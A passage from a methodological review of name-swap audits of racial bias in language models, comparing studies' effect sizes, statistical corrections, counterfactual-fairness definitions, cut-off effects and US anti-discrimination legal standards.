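The mismatch came from the schedule that assigned names to applications. Suppose a list of names repeats in the order White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, and a program assigns them in turn to twelve applications. Because twelve is a multiple of four, the first application always gets a White-associated name and the second a Black-associated one, however many rounds are run. Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule had a flaw of this kind. The main study avoided it because every application appeared under every name.

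To confirm the explanation, the researchers collected new data in which every application had the same number of names from each group. In these data, the effect of the rewording was only +0.01.

None of the other safeguards would have caught this error. The false gap was large and precisely estimated, so it would have remained significant after a strict correction, and a planted gap would have added to it. Comparing the average baseline score of the texts that each group received would catch the error, provided the comparison is repeated for every subset of the data that is analyzed separately.

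### Do the models recognise the test?

Lukk suggests that models split money equally in obvious comparisons because they recognise a bias test, or because the prompts resemble bias tests from their training. There is some evidence that such cues matter. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, six open models used "they" more often and "he" less often when prompts mentioned gender or looked like test questions. Lukk also offers a more favourable explanation, that equal treatment is correct when two appeals differ only in the name.

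Lukk supports the idea that the behaviour is specific to race and gender by noting that models rarely split money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of the need. But the cause, unlike a name, is a plausible reason to treat people differently. Vohra and Ravikiran made a better comparison, using applications that differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. They also asked the models what the requests were for, once with a list of possible answers and once as an open question.

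| Applications in the ranking | Rankings that were tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, names of different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different, names of different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different, names of the same race and gender | 0% | 74% | 5% |

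The models tied all the applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so ties are not specific to race. This suggests that the models treat equal applications equally, especially since the instructions allowed ties. The models may still have tied the applications because they recognised a test, since they called these comparisons fairness tests as often as they did the race comparisons. Ties between otherwise identical applications also do not show how a model would rank applications that differ in other ways.

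The table also shows that the list of answers led the models to identify rankings as fairness tests. With the list, they chose that answer for 74% of the rankings in which every name came from the same group, although those rankings could not test for racial or gender bias.

Most sentiment comparisons show a model one text at a time, which seems to make the purpose of the test much harder to guess. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked about single applications, the models picked "fairness test" from a list about half the time, but none gave that answer in their own words.

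## How large the gaps are and how often they survive

In the 2018 competition, 186 of 219 systems showed a racial gap that survived correction, but none of the 36 comparisons in the 2026 audit of hiring, lending and triage did. Several other studies help explain the difference. Those on sentiment and emotion come first, because a gap in tone has different consequences from a gap in salary offers.

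### Sentiment and emotion

In *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, Kadan and colleagues (2023) trained four older language models to recognise emotions and tested them on three sets of sentence pairs, including the Equity Evaluation Corpus. For BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, that corpus produced twelve tests of race, one for each model and emotion. Six had p-values below 0.05, ranging from about 10⁻²⁷ (fear in BERT) to 0.041 (anger in XLNet). Only the XLNet anger result loses significance after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction over the twelve tests. Three of the five remaining results fit the stereotype, with less joy or more anger for African American names. In the other two, the models found more fear in sentences with European American names.

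As in the 2018 study, larger differences did not always have smaller p-values, because the t-test depends on how consistently scores move in one direction. Changing the names moved BERT's sadness scores by an average of 0.056 in either direction, the largest such change in the twelve tests, but the p-value was 0.60. BERT's joy scores moved by only 0.005, with a p-value of 0.002. Kadan and colleagues also counted sentences instead of names, as the earlier study had.

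A much higher share of results survived in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026). The researchers showed 600 fact-checked headlines to four small, recent models and asked for reactions on six scales, such as calm to angry and fearless to fearful. Each prompt began "Pretend you are", followed by an age, a race and a gender, but no name. Some also said whether the headline was true.

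For each model, scale and type of headline, the researchers estimated four effects: Black against White, Asian against White, female against male, and older against younger. Of the 368 usable estimates, 281 were significant before correction and 276 after. The Black against White estimates were the most consistent. Of these 92 estimates, 84 were significant before correction, all 84 remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and 75 did after Holm's. In 82 of the 84, the model gave the Black persona the more negative reaction.

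These gaps were also large. The median odds ratio was 0.68 without the true-or-false label and 0.61 with it. If half of a White persona's ratings were positive, an odds ratio of 0.61 would mean that 38% of the Black persona's were. The gap was about as large on the 558 headlines that had nothing to do with race, immigration or policing, which suggests that it didn't arise only because the models associated Black people with more negative reactions to news about race.

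### Decisions, prices and treatment

In the hiring study by An and colleagues, five models wrote acceptance or rejection emails given little information about the applicant beyond a first name. The highest and lowest acceptance rates among six race-and-gender groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers compared each group with the model's average, and 16 of the 30 tests had p-values below 0.05. Fifteen were below 0.01, low enough to pass a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 30 tests. Hispanic men's names had the lowest acceptance rate in three of the five models. When women's and men's names are weighted equally, Black-associated names were accepted more often than White-associated ones in three models and less often in two.

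Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 several hiring tasks with the same 320 first names. When choosing among four candidates, one from each racial group, both models chose White-associated names most often in at least half of the occupations where the difference was significant. They also favoured White men when suggesting a salary from only a name and an occupation. But when the prompt included a biography, each model offered Black men significantly more than White men in 16 of 28 occupations, and less in only one or two. Most of the gaps in favour of other groups were below 2%. The statistical model had a term for the biography but none for the name.

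Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) wrote 42 prompts for *What's in a Name?*, each asking for a number, such as an opening offer for a used car, a candidate's chance of winning an election or a starting salary. Running each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names produced 168,000 answers, mainly from GPT-4. Black-associated names were at a disadvantage in most scenarios, with basketball as the consistent exception. Adding a relevant figure to the prompt, such as the car's market value, removed the gap in most scenarios.

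Haim and colleagues also plotted the average result for each name and found that the disadvantage did not come from a few outliers. However, they paired every Black-associated first name with the surname Washington and every White-associated one with Becker. If GPT-4 reacted to either surname, all the names in that group would shift together, and the plot would look the same.

The newer résumé-screening study *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models. One favoured White-associated names, giving a "yes" to only the White-associated name in 953 pairs of résumés and to only the Black-associated name in 443. The other thirteen all leaned towards Black-associated names. Nine of these thirteen gaps, ranging from 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, were significant before correction, and seven remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The paper describes this as a reversal between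 older and newer models, but its evidence for the older models comes from only one model.

The largest set of null results comes from the second study in the pain audit by Young and Matthews. They tested 17 models, some with several settings, on six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician wrote for an earlier project, Q-Pain. The prompt gave the patient's race and sex either directly or through a name. They compared the pain ratings and opioid decisions for seven identities with those for a White man. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05, and none remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In the Q-Pain cases, no pain rating differed by more than 0.17 points out of 10.

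Of the 1,386 comparisons, 672 had almost no chance of surviving because they used only six cases each. The researchers treated each case as one observation, and with six observations their test cannot give a p-value below 2/64, or 0.031. The other 714 comparisons used the Q-Pain cases and were a fairer test.

Young and Matthews also applied Holm's correction separately to each set of seven identities. Six differences remained significant, in five of the 102 sets based on Q-Pain. In all six, race was stated directly and the model gave Black patients a higher pain rating or more opioids than the White man. Holm's correction allows a false positive in up to 5% of sets, or about five, so chance could explain this many. It less easily explains why all six go in the same direction, although some came from the same model and are not independent.

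### The results side by side

The table compares these studies with the earlier ones. The corrected counts for Kadan and colleagues and for An and colleagues were calculated from their published p-values.

| Study | Models | Race signalled by | Outcome and size of gap | Significant results | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sentiment and emotion* | | | | | |
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) | 219 competition entries | Names | Score from 0 to 1: mostly about 0.01 | 186 of 219 (Bonferroni) | 151 fit the stereotype, 35 opposite |
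| Kadan and colleagues (2023) | BERT, GPT-2, XLNet | Names | Emotion score: 0.005 to 0.056, ignoring sign | 6 of 12 uncorrected, 5 after Benjamini-Hochberg | Mixed |
| Guidetti and Ryan (2026) | 3 GPT models | Stated race | Score from −1 to 1: 0.15 between African American and European | 0 of 36 (Tukey) | None established |
| AlDahoul and colleagues (2026) | 4 | Stated race | Reactions to headlines: median odds ratio 0.61 to 0.68 | 84 of 92 for Black against White (Benjamini-Hochberg) | 82 more negative for Black personas |
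| *Labels describing a person* | | | | | |
| Törnberg (2026) | 19 | Names | Share of "yes" answers: mostly 0.01 to 0.04 | 116 of 2,964 (Benjamini-Hochberg) | Depends on the trait |
| *Decisions, prices and treatment* | | | | | |
| An and colleagues (2024) | 5 | Names | Acceptance: 1.6 to 3.8 points between extremes | 16 of 30 uncorrected, at least 15 after Benjamini-Hochberg | Hispanic men lowest in 3 models |
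| Nghiem and colleagues (2024) | 2 | Names | Salary with biography: mostly below 2% | 35 of 56 uncorrected, Black against White men | 32 favour Black men |
| Haim and colleagues (2024) | Mainly GPT-4 | Names | Prices, odds and salaries: varies | Most scenarios | Mostly against Black names |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) | 14 | Names | "Yes" to a résumé: 0.37 to 3.01 points in newer models | At most 8 of 14 (Bonferroni) | 1 favours White names, the rest Black names |
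| Morla and colleagues (2026) | 4 | Names | Hiring score: 1.4 to 2.7 points of 100 between extremes | 4 of 34 (corrected) | White men lowest |
| Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) | 5 | Names | Hiring rating from 1 to 5: 0.047 | 0 of 36 (Benjamini-Hochberg) | None established |
| Young and Matthews (2026) | 17 | Names and stated race | Pain rating from 0 to 10: at most 0.17 in Q-Pain cases | 0 of 1,386 (Benjamini-Hochberg) | None established |

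Averaging the shares in the fifth column would be a mistake, because each has a different denominator. The 219 are whole systems, while Törnberg's 2,964 are combinations of a model, a question and a minority group. Morla and colleagues ran 34 tests, each for any difference among six groups, and Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 tests each combined five models. For the headlines study's 276 out of 281, the denominator includes only results that were already significant. The 276 are 75% of all 368 estimates.

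Most of the gaps between names are between about 0.005 and 0.04, measured on scales from 0 to 1 or as shares of decisions. The main exception in the table is the headlines study, which stated race directly. The share of significant results varies far more than the size of the gaps.

### Precision, units and corrections

Much of the variation comes from how precisely each study measured its gaps. Most of the 2018 systems had gaps of about 0.01, as did some of the gaps Törnberg highlights. But the 2018 systems gave finely graded, repeatable scores, while Törnberg's models answered yes or no. With about 750 pairs per test and answers that differ in 10% of pairs, the standard error is about 0.012, so a gap has to reach about 0.036 to remain significant after his correction. A gap of 0.01 would therefore have been significant in most of the 2018 tests but almost undetectable in his.

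Limited precision also weakens the pain audit's evidence about decisions. In the first of the audit's two studies, the minimum detectable effect for recommending a strong opioid was between 4 and 14 percentage points. The largest gap that An and colleagues found in acceptance rates was 3.8 points, so a gap of that size in opioid decisions could easily have gone undetected. The pain ratings are stronger evidence, because in the Q-Pain cases the data ruled out differences of more than about a quarter of a point.

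Even in a large sample, how a model ranks groups can depend on the model and the script. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, collected 900,000 ratings of 45,000 full names from nine ethnic groups. When GPT-4o-mini predicted scores in a mathematics competition, it ranked White names third if they were in the Latin alphabet and first if they were in Chinese or Thai script. DeepSeek-V3 placed White, Hispanic and Black names at the bottom in every version. The names are also less varied than their number suggests, because each group's 5,000 names combine only 100 first names with 50 surnames.

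The unit of analysis probably raised some of the high shares. The 2018 and 2023 emotion studies counted sentences, and the 2024 salary analysis had no term for names. But the choice of unit cannot explain all the low shares. Törnberg also treated each pair of texts as independent, yet only 3.9% of his results survived. In the first pain study, Young and Matthews counted every pair of answers separately, although the answers came from six cases, yet only one of 112 comparisons had p < 0.05 before correction.

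Studies that correct for more tests do not always lose more of their results. The 2018 study used a strict correction for 438 tests and kept 85% of its racial results, while a milder correction for 36 tests left Vohra and Ravikiran with none. In the headlines study, correction removed only five of the 281 significant results. In the pain audit, only 1.8% of the comparisons had p-values below 0.05 before correction, so there was little to remove. Chance alone would usually put about 5% below that threshold, but many of the audit's tests were too coarse to reach that rate.

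Whether the six results favouring Black patients survived did depend on the choice of family. They survived in families of seven but not in the family of 1,386, and they would still have failed if the 672 comparisons on the six cases had been left out of the larger family. Their smallest p-value was about 0.0007, while the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the smallest p-value among the remaining 714 comparisons is 0.00007. Even the threshold for the 25th smallest is only 0.0018, and at most five of the p-values were that low.

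### Names and stated race

The headlines study might suggest that stating race produces larger gaps than signalling it with a name. Earlier tests showed that models often fail to infer race from a first name, and stating race avoids this problem. It also removes the uncertainty caused by variation between names within a group. However, one term then represents the whole group, and "African American" might give a different result from "Black".

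The pain audit compares the two cues more directly, because it used both with the same cases. Across 17 configurations, stating race raised the pain ratings of Black patients relative to White patients by a median of 0.03 points, and names raised them by 0.02. The largest differences were 0.15 points with stated race and 0.08 with names. One version of DeepSeek rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than White men's when the prompt stated race, and 0.140 points higher when it used names. The two gaps were nearly equal, but only the first remained significant after Holm's correction, so here the cue seems to have affected the precision of the estimate more than its size.

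Some results go the other way. The hiring test *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) also compared names with direct statements of race. For the model JEV, names associated with Asian people lowered an applicant's score by 0.11 points relative to White-associated names, but stating that the applicant was Asian had a negligible effect. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no significant effect on scores or ranks. Guidetti and Ryan also stated race directly, and none of their 36 comparisons survived, probably because they had only 42 answers per group.

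A strong cue is therefore not enough to produce significant results. The headlines study also differed from most audits, in which a model judges someone with a certain name. Here the model had to play a person, knowing only their age, race and gender, and say how that person felt. That task may invite stereotypes in a way that rating a résumé does not. To separate the effect of role-play from the effect of stating race, researchers could repeat the study with instructions to play Lakisha or Emily and no mention of race.

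### Newer models or different tasks

Newer models may have smaller gaps, or gaps in the opposite direction. Young and Matthews note that in pain management the findings seem to depend on model generation. An earlier study using the Q-Pain cases found significant differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, while a later study using other cases found none in GPT-4 and Gemini. The résumé results from fourteen models are consistent with this pattern.

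Model generation explains the rest of the table less well. In the 2024 studies, three of the five models in the email task already accepted Black-associated names more often than White-associated ones, and both models in the salary task offered Black men more when they had a biography. The headlines study found its large gaps in recent models. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in three of the studies, with different results. It slightly favoured Black-associated names in résumé screening, by 0.70 percentage points, and usually gave Black personas more negative reactions to headlines. In the pain audit, none of its differences was statistically significant after correction. Model generation cannot explain the contrast, because the model was the same in all three.

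The amount of other information in the prompt may matter as much. In the clearest case, the 2024 salary experiment, adding a biography reversed the order of Black and White men even though the models and names stayed the same. Figures such as a car's market value had a similar effect on GPT-4's prices. Most of the 2026 audits of decisions gave the models detailed profiles, while several of the 2024 tests gave them little more than a name. Smaller gaps in the later studies could therefore come from better models or from fuller prompts. But more information does not always narrow the gaps. Adding a description of a house created a racial gap in GPT-4's suggested offers, and only adding a price removed it.

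Gaps in decisions also tend to be small when the answer is obvious. In the email study, Mistral-7b accepted 98% to 99% of applicants described as highly qualified and fewer than 1% of those described as not qualified, whatever the group. Among the "somewhat qualified", acceptance ranged from 42.9% for White women's names to 52.8% for White men's. In the pain audit, nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the White male patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, so no other patient's rate could have been more than five percentage points higher. A study made up mainly of easy cases will find small gaps even if names affect the model's decisions in difficult ones.

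These explanations are hard to separate because the later audits of decisions tend to combine newer models, fuller prompts, stricter statistics and coarser answers. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving old and new models the same names and texts, with and without the extra information in the prompts, and analysing all the answers in the same way.

### Selective publication

Published studies may also differ from unpublished ones. If studies that find significant gaps are easier to publish, the literature will overstate both the size and the frequency of gaps. The risk is greatest for small studies, in which a gap reaches significance only if it is overestimated.

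Young and Matthews cite a systematic review of 38 studies and a scoping review of 92 that both describe bias as pervasive in clinical uses of language models. These reviews provide little evidence about how often gaps between names survive correction. Young and Matthews report that nearly all the clinical audits they discuss stated the patient's race or other attribute directly, and that researchers have rarely compared changes in the answers with the noise floor. Counting the studies that report bias would also repeat the problem of unequal denominators. A meta-analysis of name comparisons would need the size and standard error of every gap, including the insignificant ones. Researchers could then check whether the less precise studies report larger gaps, a common sign that some null results are missing.

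Selective publication could even produce the apparent improvement across model generations. When a question is new, a significant gap is more newsworthy than a null result. Once several papers have reported bias, a null result becomes interesting because it contradicts them. Either this shift or real improvement could explain why positive results from 2018 to 2024 were followed by several null results in 2026. The recent papers at least show that researchers can now publish null results.

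Selection also happens within papers. To keep their summary figure readable, Haim and colleagues included only the version of each scenario with the largest average difference. The full results are in an appendix, but a reader who judges the typical gap from the figure will overestimate it.

Individual examples can mislead in the same way. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested whether four models scored Indian résumés differently when the surname suggested a disadvantaged caste, and found no significant overall effect. When they searched the scores afterwards, they found that one model had given the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. They also report a pair with a 23-point gap in the opposite direction, so the first pair would be misleading as evidence of caste bias if read alone.

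## When a gap counts as evidence of unfair behaviour

A gap can survive every statistical check and still show only that a model's scores change with the names. To conclude that the model behaves unfairly, a researcher needs an argument with five steps:

1. Only the name differs between the two versions of the text.
2. The name is irrelevant to the task.
3. The gap is systematic.
4. The gap reflects race rather than some other property of the names.
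5. The gap puts somebody at a disadvantage.

Papers on language technology frequently use the word "bias" without specifying the harm or who suffers it, according to a 2020 review by Blodgett and colleagues that Abdullah X cites.

### Counterfactual fairness

The argument rests on an idea that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) made precise in *Counterfactual Fairness*. On their definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let A be the person's group, X everything else the system observes and Ŷ its output. Then, for every output y and every other group a′,

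P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the probability of output y for a person with features x who belongs to group a. The right side is the probability of the same output for that person if their group had been a′. The arrow means setting the group in a causal model, which is a diagram of how facts about people influence one another. The researcher starts with what is known about the person and infers the traits that group membership does not influence. They then change the group, recompute everything it influences, such as the person's school or neighbourhood, and run the system on the result.

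Kusner and colleagues give an example from car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars then overcharges that group, although its formula never uses race. If a tester changed only the race on the application form, the price would stay the same, so the tester would not detect the overcharging.

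A name swap has the same limitation. It changes one thing that race influences, the person's name, but leaves others, such as school, neighbourhood, work history and way of writing, unchanged. A model can therefore pass a name-swap test and still fail the definition, for instance by marking down everyone from certain neighbourhoods. Failing the test is more informative, because if Black-associated names lower a score and no other effect of race offsets the loss, changing the person's race would also change the score.

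Garg, Perot and colleagues (2019) gave the narrower requirement its own definition in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. A classifier f meets it if, for a text x and any version x′ with a different identity word,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest tolerable difference. The definition does not set ε, so someone has to decide whether a gap of 0.01 is acceptable.

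### Objections to the steps

The texts being compared should differ only in the name. This condition failed in the hiring audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, where a faulty schedule gave Black-associated names to weaker applications. A balanced design prevents that error, but not the subtler problem that a name can make a text more or less natural. If a story places Lakisha in a Norwegian fishing village, a model may react to the odd combination rather than to her name. Researchers can choose texts that suit both lists of names, but they should be careful about dismissing a mismatch as a technical fault. If a model treats Lakisha as out of place in an engineering society, that reflects a racial expectation, which is part of what the test is meant to detect.

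The assumption that the name is irrelevant sometimes fails. Garg and colleagues note that an insult built on a stereotype about one group may stop being an insult when the group changes, so the score ought to change too. Two other cases are harder to judge. A sentiment classifier learns from human ratings, and if the raters scored sentences about Lakisha lower, a classifier that does the same is predicting its raters accurately. A lender might find that names help to predict repayment, because names are correlated with family wealth.

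Irrelevance is at least partly a moral claim, though both cases treat it as a statistical one. Someone who asks about a letter's tone wants to know what the letter says, not how raters feel about the people in it. US law also forbids employers and lenders from using race as a predictor, however accurate it is. This step therefore depends on what the score is supposed to measure and what a decision should be based on, and more data cannot settle either question.

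A gap counts as evidence of unfair racial treatment when it is systematic across names. If a model lowers the score for Lakisha by 0.05 and raises the score for Ebony by 0.05, the average gap is zero. A person named Lakisha still gets a lower score and has a valid complaint, but about arbitrary treatment rather than racial treatment. A study can detect both problems by reporting the flip rate, or the spread between names, alongside the gap.

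For a gap to count as evidence of unfair behaviour, it should reflect race. The usual alternative explanations are class and the rarity of the names, and matched lists deal with much of that objection. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) raises a more basic objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*. She argues that race is not a single trait that a researcher can change while holding associated traits fixed, because those traits are part of what race means in a society. On this view, matching Black-associated and White-associated names on class, age and frequency may isolate something that hardly exists outside the experiment.

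This is a serious problem for anyone who calls a matched gap "the effect of race". It is a much smaller problem for the plainer claim that people with these names get lower scores, that most of them are Black, and that there is no good reason for the score to depend on the name. That claim doesn't depend on a theory of what race is, and an unmatched list of names can support it.

The last step, disadvantage, depends on how somebody uses the score.

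### When one hundredth changes the outcome

Consider a recruiter who runs reference letters through a sentiment classifier and reads only those that score at least 0.60. The classifier gives a letter 0.01 less when the candidate has a Black-associated name. The letters that matter are those that would otherwise have scored between 0.60 and 0.61, and their share is approximately

share of outcomes changed ≈ density at the cut-off × shift = 2 × 0.01 = 0.02

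At a density of 2 per unit, a strip of the scale 0.01 wide contains 2% of the letters. Of 10,000 letters about candidates with Black-associated names, about 200 drop below the cut-off and the rest keep the same outcome.

The density is not an arbitrary choice. In the running example, sentence scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and a bell curve with that spread has a density of 2.0 at its centre. It thins out further up the scale, so the effect depends on where the recruiter puts the cut-off:

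| Cut-off | Pass with White-associated name | Pass with Black-associated name | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the average | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15.9% | 14.7% | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.28% | 2.02% | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 3 standard deviations above | 0.135% | 0.114% | 0.02 | 0.85 |

As the cut-off rises, the shift changes fewer outcomes, but the group loses a larger share of its successes. At the highest cut-off, only about two letters in 10,000 get a different outcome, yet candidates with Black-associated names get through 15% less often.

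The spread of the scores matters even more. Reference letters nearly all praise the candidate, so their scores may bunch together. If their standard deviation were 0.02 instead of 0.20, the same 0.01 shift would push 19% of letters below a cut-off at the average. A developer who publishes a gap of 0.01 therefore can't tell a customer how many people it will affect. The customer can find out only by looking at the scores around its own cut-off.

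Other uses depend on averages rather than single scores. A company that tracks the average tone of 50,000 product reviews from month to month makes no decisions about individual reviewers, and the gap doesn't change the trend as long as the mix of names stays the same. But the gap can still distort comparisons between groups. A researcher who uses the classifier to compare news coverage of Black and White politicians would measure the classifier's gap along with any difference in the coverage, and might publish a difference of 0.01 that came entirely from the classifier.

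*HALF* (2025), a proposal for scoring the fairness of language models, gives more serious uses more weight in its totals, in the ratio 3:2:1. It puts news summaries and general-purpose chatbots in the mildest class because users usually have other sources and know the systems' limits. The paper acknowledges that the classes involve subjective judgement. For example, it would class medical translation as severe, though translation in general might seem mild. The threefold range also seems narrow, since losing a job is surely more than three times as bad for someone as getting a cooler summary. However, a chatbot may have a billion users, and a weight applied to each case doesn't account for how many people are affected.

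*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that organisations that deploy a model should run rigorous tests of their own, because current knowledge gives developers little insight into how their choices affect fairness in use. The cut-off example supports this, since only the deployer can observe how densely scores cluster near a cut-off.

### Do associations predict decisions?

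Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues trained hundreds of models built on word embeddings for *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021). They compared the associations in the embeddings with how unequally the finished systems performed on tasks such as detecting hate speech, and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. Researchers had long broadly assumed that models that associate a group with unpleasant words also tend to make worse decisions about it. If that were so, a sentiment gap would be a warning even where nobody had yet used the score. The systems tested are now outdated, but the finding undermined the practice of using an embedding score in place of a test of the application.

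Abdullah X's August 2026 study of Chilean surnames examined the same question in current models. It forced the models to link surnames with institutions and had them score otherwise identical applicants. It also tested whether they would infer status from a surname when the prompt allowed them to decline.

The three results differed within the same models. When the prompt let them decline, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.7 Max and two small GPT-5.4 models never inferred a person's status from a surname, although three of the four clearly linked elite surnames with prestigious institutions when forced to answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred status for every elite surname and for none of the others. It also had the strongest forced association of the eight models, yet its decisions about applicants with elite and common surnames were practically equal. There were signs of this in an earlier exploratory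 round, where GPT-5.4 Mini gave elite surnames 16.6 more points out of 100 for prestigious institutions, but its scores for the two groups differed by 0.002 points across 2,000 admissions prompts.

Across the eight models, the strength of the association and the size of the decision gap had a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.63). This estimate deserves little weight because, with eight models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. Also, if surnames hardly affect any model's decisions, the decision gaps are mostly noise, which will not correlate with anything. The better evidence is that the same models had large associations and near-zero decision gaps.

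However, the design gave associations little opportunity to affect the result. Every record set out four kinds of legitimate evidence, and the prompts in the main test stated how much each should count, so a model could almost calculate the answer. Abdullah X also tested a version without the weights, and again no difference between elite and common surnames remained significant after correction. But judging an application with clear evidence differs greatly from judging the tone of a letter, where the model has no formula.

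For race-associated first names, the closest evidence is Törnberg's annotation study, in which the models called people with Black-associated names self-disciplined less often but hireable more often. Predicting the hiring answer from the trait would therefore have given the wrong direction. A gap in tone or in a trait is a reason to test a model's decisions, but it does not reliably predict them.

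In the surname study, Abdullah X also gave the models records with no name. Compared with these, Qwen 3.7 Max scored records 2.7 points lower when they had an elite surname, 3.3 lower with a common one and 5.8 lower with a rare one. Comparing only two names cannot detect a penalty that all names share, or show whether a gap arises because the model marks one group down or the other up.

### Gaps that favour minority names

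In several recent studies, including *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and the hiring tests by Morla and colleagues, most gaps favoured minority names. Whether such a result counts as unfair depends on which side one takes in a disagreement much older than language models, between what legal scholars call anti-classification and anti-subordination.

The first view holds that it is wrong to let race affect the decision at all. Greg did nothing to deserve a lower score than Jamal, and his claim to equal treatment is no weaker because other people called Greg have done well. Counterfactual fairness also protects both of them, since its equation must hold whichever group the person starts in. US employment law applies the same standard to every group. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that majority-group plaintiffs in discrimination cases do not have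 to meet a higher standard of proof than other plaintiffs.

People who hold the second view think that discrimination is wrong because it keeps a group in a lower position. In a 2004 résumé experiment, employers favoured White-sounding names. On this view, a model that gives Black-associated names an extra hundredth of a point does not add to anyone's subordination and may slightly reduce it. They would argue that calling the two gaps equally unfair ignores how applicants are treated outside the test.

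Two features of these gaps are a problem for the second view. First, a model's lean benefits applicants with distinctive names whether or not they have suffered a loss, and it does nothing for a Black applicant called Emily. Second, the lean is unexplained, nobody chose it openly, and it might reverse with the model's next version. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a voluntary, temporary plan to admit more Black workers to a training programme, but the employer and the union had negotiated that plan and could explain its purpose and limits.

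How much the two views differ in practice also depends on the task. When applicants compete for a fixed number of places, any advantage for one name is a disadvantage for another, so even someone who objects only to disadvantage has to count Greg's loss. The views lead to different judgments when a model rates letters one at a time or chooses how warmly to answer, because one person's higher score doesn't make anyone else worse off.

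A signed estimate of the gap, reported with a two-sided test, lets readers judge the result whether they count a gap in either direction as evidence of unfairness or only a gap in one particular direction. An unsigned range or distance supports only the first standard, because it doesn't show which group's names scored higher.

### Legal standards

US discrimination law has long addressed the question of when a difference between groups is large enough to need an explanation. Its best-known rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, the agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below 80% of the highest group's rate. A smaller difference could still count if it was significant in both statistical and practical terms,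 and a larger one might not if it was based on small numbers.

Courts have relied more on significance tests. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand jury selection in Texas, the Supreme Court remarked that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations from the expected number would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random with respect to ethnicity. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. The Court applied the same reasoning to teacher hiring later that year.

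The rules can disagree, as three comparisons show. The last is invented.

| Comparison | Selection rates | Ratio | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callbacks in the 2004 résumé experiment | 6.45% and 9.65% | 0.67 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet, White men's and Black women's names | 50.0% and 64.6% | 0.77 | 1.4 |
| Two groups of 100,000 applicants | 49% and 50% | 0.98 | 4.5 |

The résumé experiment fails both tests. The Sonnet result, from the study by Morla and colleagues, falls below four fifths but is based on only 48 decisions per group, and treating them all as independent is generous. In the invented case, the ratio is close to 1, but the difference is far larger than chance would produce.

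A federal appeals court faced a similar case in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Nearly 99% of Black police officers and more than 99% of White officers had passed a hair drug test, a difference of about one percentage point. Because the difference was statistically significant and some people had lost their jobs, the court held that the officers did not also have to show that it was large in practical terms. Even after a group shows such a difference, an employer can defend the procedure as job-related and necessary for the business, and the group can reply that a less unequal alternative would have served as well.

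New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited every year and to publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates impact ratios by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because an employer can conclude that its tool falls outside the law's definition.

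In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral procedure with unequal results. The order did not take away workers' right to sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Some states have moved the other way, including Illinois, where a law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in hiring in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group.

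### Why selection rules do not fit sentiment scores

A ratio makes sense for selection rates because zero means that nobody was selected, but a sentiment scale has no such zero. In the running example, the averages are 0.50 and 0.51, and their ratio is 0.98. If the same classifier's scores are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the averages become 0.00 and 0.02, and the ratio becomes zero.

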